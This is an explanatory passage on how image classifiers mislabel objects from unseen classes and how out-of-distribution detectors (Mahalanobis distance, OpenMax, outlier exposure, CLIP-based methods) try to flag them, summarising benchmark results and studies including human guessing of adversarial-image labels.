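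They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to test whether other networks were less confident about these pictures than about known ones. Random guessing would score 16.7%, because the test mixed the 2,000 unseen pictures with 10,000 known ones. AlexNet scored 15.4%, VGG-16 16.6% and DenseNet-121 16.1%. Larger and newer designs did a little better, with 18.0% for ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer.

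Pictures chosen because they fooled ResNet-50 were also especially hard for AlexNet, so the networks' overconfidence is related. But the score doesn't show whether the networks give a picture the same label. It would be the same if one network confidently labeled a picture "crane" and another confidently labeled it "maypole" as it would if both had labeled it "crane".

The selection also hides how common the problem is. Suppose ResNet-50 confidently labels 2,000 of 100,000 pictures of unseen classes, and a second network confidently labels 1,800 of those 2,000. The overlap is 90%, but only 1.8% of all the pictures fool both networks. If the counts were 50,000 and 45,000 instead, the overlap would still be 90%, but 45% of all the pictures would fool both. Someone who receives only the selected pictures can't tell these situations apart, and can't see any pictures that fool only the second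 network.

Choosing confidently labelled pictures may also favour pictures that contain a known object, which would partly justify the confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 pictures from ImageNet-O by hand and kept 309. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that their best detector, when set to accept 95% of known pictures, accepted 18.0% of the full set as familiar but only 12.3% of the cleaned part. These figures also suggest that newer networks partly avoid the weakness of the 2019 networks, though some of them had already been trained on labels for these objects.

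### Other sets of known classes

The assigned label also depends on which labels are available. If the invented network lost its "circle" label but otherwise stayed the same, it would label the original hexagon "square", with a probability of 75%. If its developers retrained it with octagons as an additional class, it might label most hexagons "octagon".

A researcher can measure this by counting how many labels stay the same when the known classes change. Suppose the original network labels 80 hexagons "circle". After the researcher replaces triangles with stars and retrains, 60 of those 80 (75%) are still labeled "circle". Retraining also changes some labels by chance, so the researcher also needs to retrain on the original classes for comparison. If 72 of the 80 (90%) keep their label in that case, the change of classes accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points lost.

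Sasli and Coughlin ran a controlled experiment of this kind, although they measured how quickly a classifier learns a withheld class and not which label the class gets first. For each of 21 kinds of glitch, they set up two groups of five known classes. Two known classes were the same in both groups. The other three were either the withheld class's nearest neighbours or its farthest. They measured nearness by how well two classes separate along the most useful direction in the features:

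separation = |difference between the class averages| / √(variance of one class + variance of the other)

They then added examples of the withheld class to the training set, using the same examples with both groups. They estimated how many examples the classifier needed to recognise 80% of new members of that class while mislabelling 1% of known-class images as members. The median was 4.3 examples with near neighbours and 1.6 with distant ones. Distant neighbours helped for 18 classes, hurt for 2 and made no difference for 1.

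The 1% limit could have produced some of this effect, because known classes that look nothing like the new one rarely cause false alarms. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a limit based only on the two shared classes. After five examples, recognition was still better with distant neighbours for 16 classes and worse for 3.

In the CIFAR-100 test, four closely related classes were replaced with four from other groups, and five others stayed the same. For 99 of the 100 withheld classes, the best recognition with up to 40 examples was higher with the replacements than with the related classes. The Gravity Spy classifier was a set of decision trees, and the CIFAR-100 classifier was a simple one that used a ResNet-50's features, so the effect isn't limited to one type of model.

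However, the increase in separation didn't predict how many fewer examples a glitch class would need (correlation −0.04). The choice of neighbours also had a weaker effect on whether the class looked unfamiliar before any examples were added; detection improved for only 12 of the 21 classes. Near neighbours probably slow learning because they compete with the new class for the same images. They are therefore also likely candidates for the label the network first gives the new class, but testing this would require recording the labels before adding any examples.

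### Does training on more classes help?

Adding known classes may also change the features that a network learns. Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) tested this in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* by training a ResNet-18 on some classes and using its features to sort pictures of other classes into groups. They gave the sorting program the number of new classes, named each group after its most common class, and counted the pictures whose class matched their group's name.

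Most of the pictures were simple drawn shapes, and in many experiments the classes were different positions or angles. Accuracy rose with the number of known classes, quickly at first and then hardly at all. It was often close to 100% for new positions between known ones, and usually lower for those outside the known range.

Unseen shapes were much harder. The researchers made 20 shapes that change step by step from a square to a circle, trained the network on some and had the program sort others. With two new shapes to separate, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 56%, and the lowest possible score with this method is 50% for two equal-sized classes. Training on more shapes made little difference, and no plateau appeared. Neighbouring steps between a square and a circle differ very little, so these results don't show that networks are bad at shape in general.

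The experiment measures grouping rather than assigned labels, but the two are connected. If two new shapes have nearly the same features, a classifier that uses those features has to give them nearly the same labels. Finding that it labels both "circle" would then be close to making the same observation twice.

On photographs of 200 bird species, more known classes also generally helped. But Sarkar and colleagues found no consistent difference between new species from the same families as the known ones and new species from other families, so the advantage of familiarity they saw with drawings did not clearly carry over to real objects. The larger ResNet-50 had no consistent advantage over ResNet-18 on the drawn shapes.

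### Can people guess the label?

If people could predict a network's labels, researchers would have less need to test every new shape. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can do this, using pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks. Some were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", some looked like television static, and others were altered pictures of real digits or objects. In most experiments, participants guessed what a machine had called each picture. About 200 people took part in each experiment except the last, which had 400.

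Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated the average share of pictures on which participants matched the network. The table gives both measures.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
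|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract pattern: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Find the static picture that fits a label, from 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess the network's wrong digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
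| Photograph with an altered corner: network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D object: network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses gets one match on average, so two matches put a participant above chance. The original method also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would have put 45% of blindfolded participants above chance. Yet none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half or more of the pictures.

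Agreement also depended heavily on the picture. It was high for a few, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like one, but at or below chance for 21 of the 48.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers. When people chose among the network's label and three random ones, they agreed with the network on 49.8% of the pictures. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives also fitted the picture, where guessing would give 25%. For example, the network labelled a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could apparently use colour or curvature to narrow down the options but couldn't tell which of the remaining labels the network had given. Replacing a picture with another that the network labelled just as confidently could also move agreement from well above chance to below it.

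In a further experiment, the researchers used 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Pairs of networks agreed on these pictures more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible. The networks agreed so often because the researchers had selected the 20 pictures for that agreement from 10,000 computer-generated ones. The result shows that ten architectures can give a meaningless pattern the same label, but not that they usually do. Selection may also partly explain the low agreement with people, because one of the researchers first removed any pictures that looked like the object the networks named.

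Subtle changes to ordinary photographs also affect people much less than networks. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people chose the label that the change favoured on 52% of trials, while a network chose it on 85.3%.

Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish looking like something from being it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't make this distinction, and their participants couldn't express it because they also had to pick a label. People may do better with ordinary unseen objects, since a goat looks somewhat like a cow, whereas these pictures all came from attempts to fool a network.

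## Can a system notice that none of its labels fits?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector lets a program reject a picture instead of labelling it. The detector scores each picture and flags it if the score falls on the unfamiliar side of a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of pictures from known classes, then report the share of pictures from unseen classes that it also accepts. That share is easier to interpret than AUROC because it is the rate at which the detector misses unseen objects at that threshold.

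### Scores from the output and from the features

The simplest detectors use numbers the classifier has already computed:

top-probability score = largest p_k

top-logit score = largest s_k

A low value counts as unfamiliar. Other detectors use distance in feature space, most often the Mahalanobis distance:

squared distance = smallest value, over the known classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

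h is the list of the picture's feature values, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ measures how much the features vary within the classes, both separately and together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot.

Suppose the average circle in the invented network has a curvature of 1 and no corners or elongation, and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. All three scores then flag the hexagon. Its top probability is 58% and its top logit is 1.6, compared with 99.7% and 4 for the average circle, and it lies about 6.8 standard deviations from that circle. If a bolder drawing triples the hexagon's features, its top logit rises to 4.8, so a detector that uses the top logit would accept it. The distance detector would still flag it, because the distance grows to about 21 standard deviations.

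All three scores fail on a ring, which is a circle with a hole in it. None of the network's features responds to the hole, so the ring gets exactly the same scores as a circle.

### An extra output for "unknown"

A classifier can also have an output for "unknown". OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, adds one without training the network on unknown objects. For each known class, it stores the average list of logits over the training pictures that the network labels correctly. It then fits a curve to the distances of the pictures farthest from that average. For a new picture, the curve gives an estimated probability w_j that the picture is an outlier for class j. OpenMax uses this to move part of each leading class's logit to the unknown class:

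new logit of class j = s_j × (1 − r_j × w_j)

logit of "unknown" = sum over j of s_j × r_j × w_j

The weight r_j is largest for the top-scoring class and falls with rank. If the hexagon is a clear outlier for every class, each w_j is 1. With r_j set to 2/3 for circle, 1/3 for square and 0 for triangle, the circle logit drops from 1.6 to 0.53 and the square logit from 1.0 to 0.67, while the "unknown" logit is 1.4. Softmax then gives "unknown" the highest probability, 47%.

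Bendale and Boult tested AlexNet on 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 pictures from 360 older ImageNet categories outside those classes, and 15,000 artificial pictures designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 pictures correctly than the best threshold on the top probability. It was especially good at rejecting the artificial pictures, so the gain on real unseen objects may have been smaller. Bendale and Boult expected it to fail to reject some close relatives of known classes, such as another kind of shark.

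The method still performs fairly well. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.89 for the method on test sets far from the training data, using an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.85 for the top probability.

Developers can instead train an "unknown" output on pictures of miscellaneous objects. A related method, outlier exposure, keeps the original list of labels but trains the network to be undecided about such pictures:

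loss = error on known pictures + α × (error, on outside pictures, against equal probabilities for all classes)

The number α sets how much the outside pictures count.

### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores measure the wrong thing. A low top probability means that the network is undecided between known labels, and a large feature distance means that the picture's features are unusual. An object from an unseen class may produce neither. A network trained to tell cats from trucks needs features that differ between cats and trucks, but its training doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. It may therefore give a dog features close to a cat's and confidently label it a cat.

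In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled about 95% of test pictures correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Output scores can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

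The opposite error also occurs, because a network can be undecided about a picture of a known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with pictures of unseen classes, output scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Networks trained on only three classes are a weak test, so the researchers also tried ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of pictures labeled as known or unseen, then tested it on new pictures from the same sources. Even with those labels, it could not fully separate ImageNet's known classes from those of ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little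 too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. But a detector that has never seen the unseen classes would be unlikely to find the same boundary.

Often the useful features are present, but the detector has no way to select them. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best suited a given test set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one transformer, the directions that suited ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on living species. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A classifier trained with the correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known classes matched it. That study measured how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off, so the gap isn't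 limited to ordinary features.

Adding an "unknown" class helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar objects that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with unseen classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known objects with a changed appearance, because the network had learned to make uncertain predictions for unfamiliar-looking pictures in general.

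Training may discard even differences that seem obvious. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one kind of picture at a time, such as satellite images or slides of colon tissue. If every training picture is a tissue slide, knowing that a picture is a slide doesn't help to predict its label. They prove that an idealised network, which keeps only the information its task requires, loses this fact completely. Real networks don't compress their inputs that far, but the effect was still visible. With the colon slides, a threshold on the top probability accepted 59% of slides from held-out classes and 53% of unrelated pictures, such as digits and street scenes.

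Their remedy was to filter pictures first, using features from a separate network pretrained on many kinds of image. Averaged over ten datasets, one distance detector accepted 26% of foreign pictures without the filter and 2.5% with it. It accepted 64% of pictures from held-out classes either way. The filter therefore catches pictures from the wrong source, but not new classes within a familiar kind of picture.

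### How well current detectors do

Li and colleagues show that training doesn't guarantee the features a detector needs, but they don't show that those features are usually missing. A network that separates 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to learn far more features than one that separates aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with CIFAR-100, detection improved when they trained the network on 80 additional classes, which also suggests that training on more classes teaches a network more features.

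Recent benchmark results give a fair idea of how well such features work. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared 11 detectors on 11 ImageNet networks. The table gives averages for four of the detectors, with the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures from known classes.

| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: unseen pictures accepted | Far: AUROC | Far: unseen pictures accepted |
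|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.77 | 73% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Top logit | 0.76 | 71% | 0.84 | 50% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 64% | 0.92 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 60% | 0.94 | 29% |

Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance with every picture's features first rescaled to the same length. VarRatio, which Lee and Kang introduced, also uses the spread of the distances:

VarRatio = log(smallest squared distance to a class) − log(variance of the squared distances over all classes)

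A picture from a known class is typically close to one class and at widely varying distances from the others. VarRatio is high for pictures that are far from every class by roughly the same amount.

An AUROC of 0.94 is strong evidence that ImageNet features carry a lot of information about unfamiliar pictures, and it counts against the claim that the whole approach is misguided. The evidence is much weaker for near classes, where even the best of these detectors accepted 60% of the unseen pictures. The averages also combine very different results from different networks. For example, a score that combines all the logits had an AUROC of 0.90 on one network and 0.53 on another.

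Classes far from the training classes aren't always easier to detect than near ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *AOE* (2026) reports that the top probability has an AUROC of 0.80 on near test sets and 0.78 on far ones. Lee and Kang also found near sets easier with their own CIFAR-100 networks.

### Detectors that learn to recognise the test set

Some detectors score much higher because researchers fitted them to examples of unfamiliar pictures. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to half of the pictures in an outside dataset and tested it on the other half. On ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.989. When they instead fitted the same kind of detector to all but one of the outside datasets and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.917, and the share of unfamiliar pictures it accepted rose from 5% to 35%.

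With CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. That is worse than the 0.81 of VarRatio, which uses no outside pictures at all.

The fitted detectors had partly learned which known classes each outside dataset resembles. If one dataset's pictures mostly lie near "plant pot", for example, a detector can learn to flag pictures near "plant pot", which won't help with a dataset whose pictures lie near "honeycomb". Lee and Kang showed this by giving a detector a picture's distances to all the class averages, either in the original order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, switching to a new dataset lowered AUROC by 0.083 with unsorted distances and by 0.031 with sorted ones.

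For linear detectors, they derive a formula for the loss:

loss in separation = L × (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance between the average known picture and the average picture of the new dataset, measured in standard deviations. θ is the angle between the direction from the first average to the second and the average direction of the datasets used for fitting. The detector loses none of its ability to separate the new dataset if that dataset differs from the known classes in the same direction as the fitting datasets (θ is zero), and all of it if the directions are unrelated (cos θ is zero). Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

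Some tuning avoids this problem. When Lee and Kang chose only one constant, using the dataset the benchmark sets aside for tuning, the results carried over to other datasets almost unchanged.

### Red ink, black ink and the Invisible Gorilla Effect

An unfamiliar thing can be easier to detect when it resembles the training data, although researchers usually assume the opposite. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, after labelling the colours of unfamiliar marks in 11,355 images from three public datasets and testing 40 detection methods. In one test, the classifier had learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for pictures with red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for pictures with black ink.

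The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. In later studies, people noticed unexpected objects more often when the objects resembled what they were watching.

Anthony and colleagues tested whether the colours of the marks were responsible. They recoloured charts that appear in some of the skin photographs, and most methods again did better when the colour was close to the lesions' colour. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Hearts look bright in X-rays, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, the method detected dark squares better.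 The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

The likely explanation is that feature distances are scaled by how much known pictures vary in each direction. Suppose black ink shifts a picture's features by 1.0 in a direction where known pictures have a standard deviation of 1.0, while red ink shifts them by only 0.3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. The black ink causes the larger change, but it counts as 1 standard deviation and the red ink as 3, so the detector rates the red ink as more unusual. In the skin networks, the directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have high variance, though the correlation was moderate (0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap between similar and dissimilar colours for several methods.

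Methods based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the marks had dissimilar colours, while methods that mainly use the network's output lost 1.5. This fits the explanation, but the output-based methods weren't better overall, because many of them did poorly even when the colours were similar.

Most of these cases involve marks added to familiar pictures, not new classes. A lesion with ink beside it is still malignant or benign, so one of the classifier's labels is still correct. The closest cases to unseen classes were ink stains on pills and metal nuts, which the researchers treated as a new type of defect. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.71 for stains close in colour to the nuts and 0.37 for the other stains, but there were only 16 pictures of stained nuts. The study doesn't show whether a whole unseen object would be easier to flag if it resembled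 the parts of known objects that a network relies on.

### When the right name is missing from the list

With an image-text model such as CLIP, the user can change the list of labels at any time. Adding the word "hexagon" gives the model a correct label for hexagons without any retraining. But the user has to expect hexagons, because if the list contains only "circle", "square" and "triangle", a hexagon still gets one of those names.

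Thresholds don't easily fix this. Miller and colleagues found that when they set the threshold loosely enough for image-text models to catch most known objects, many of the accepted labels were wrong. With a stricter threshold, the models missed many known objects. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, that longer label lists make CLIP-like models perform worse. Each added label may fit some unexpected object, but it's also another possible wrong answer for all the others.

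Instead of trying to name every possible object, the user can add a few deliberately vague descriptions, such as "an unrelated object". Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied detectors of this kind. The score is the share of the best-matching known name in a softmax over all the descriptions:

score = exp(m_best) / (sum of exp(m) over the known names + sum of exp(m) over the extra descriptions)

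Here m is the score for how well the picture matches a description. Suppose an image-text model gave the hexagon the same scores as the invented network's logits, plus a score of 2.0 for "an unrelated object". The added description would lower the share for "circle" from 58% to 31%. For a real circle that scored 4 for "circle" and 0 for "an unrelated object", the "circle" share would still be about 98%.

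The method depends on two tendencies that the researchers observed in CLIP. Known objects match their best name more closely than unseen objects match theirs. The difference between how well an image matches the best known name and how well it matches the vague description also separates the two groups better than the best name's match alone. Both tendencies hold only on average. For example, pictures of textures lay close to known ImageNet pictures in a map of CLIP's features, and the detector did poorly on them.

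They also conclude that image-text detectors do better than image-only detectors, because text helps to identify new concepts that look ordinary. Formally, they claim only that the combined system does at least as well as the worse of an image-only and a text-only system. This is a very weak claim, because a text-only system can't see the picture. The stronger claim depends on their experimental comparisons.

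Choosing the extra descriptions more carefully can help. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 on textures, using CLIP and ImageNet's class names. On the near set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand, the AUROC was 0.84, and the method failed to flag 61% of the unseen pictures. CLIP's training data probably included many of these objects.

Newer systems use multimodal language models, which can answer questions about a picture. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a system that questions such a model over several rounds, and the paper reports consistent gains over earlier CLIP-based methods. Its near tests used sets of only 10 and 20 ImageNet classes, so there were far fewer known names to confuse with a new object than on the full ImageNet list.

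The wording of the descriptions is a weak point of the CLIP-based detectors. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary image noise had little effect on detection, but rephrasing the descriptions often changed the results considerably, and corrupting the text usually made them worse. Two users with the same model, pictures and known classes could therefore flag different objects as unfamiliar just because they worded their descriptions differently.
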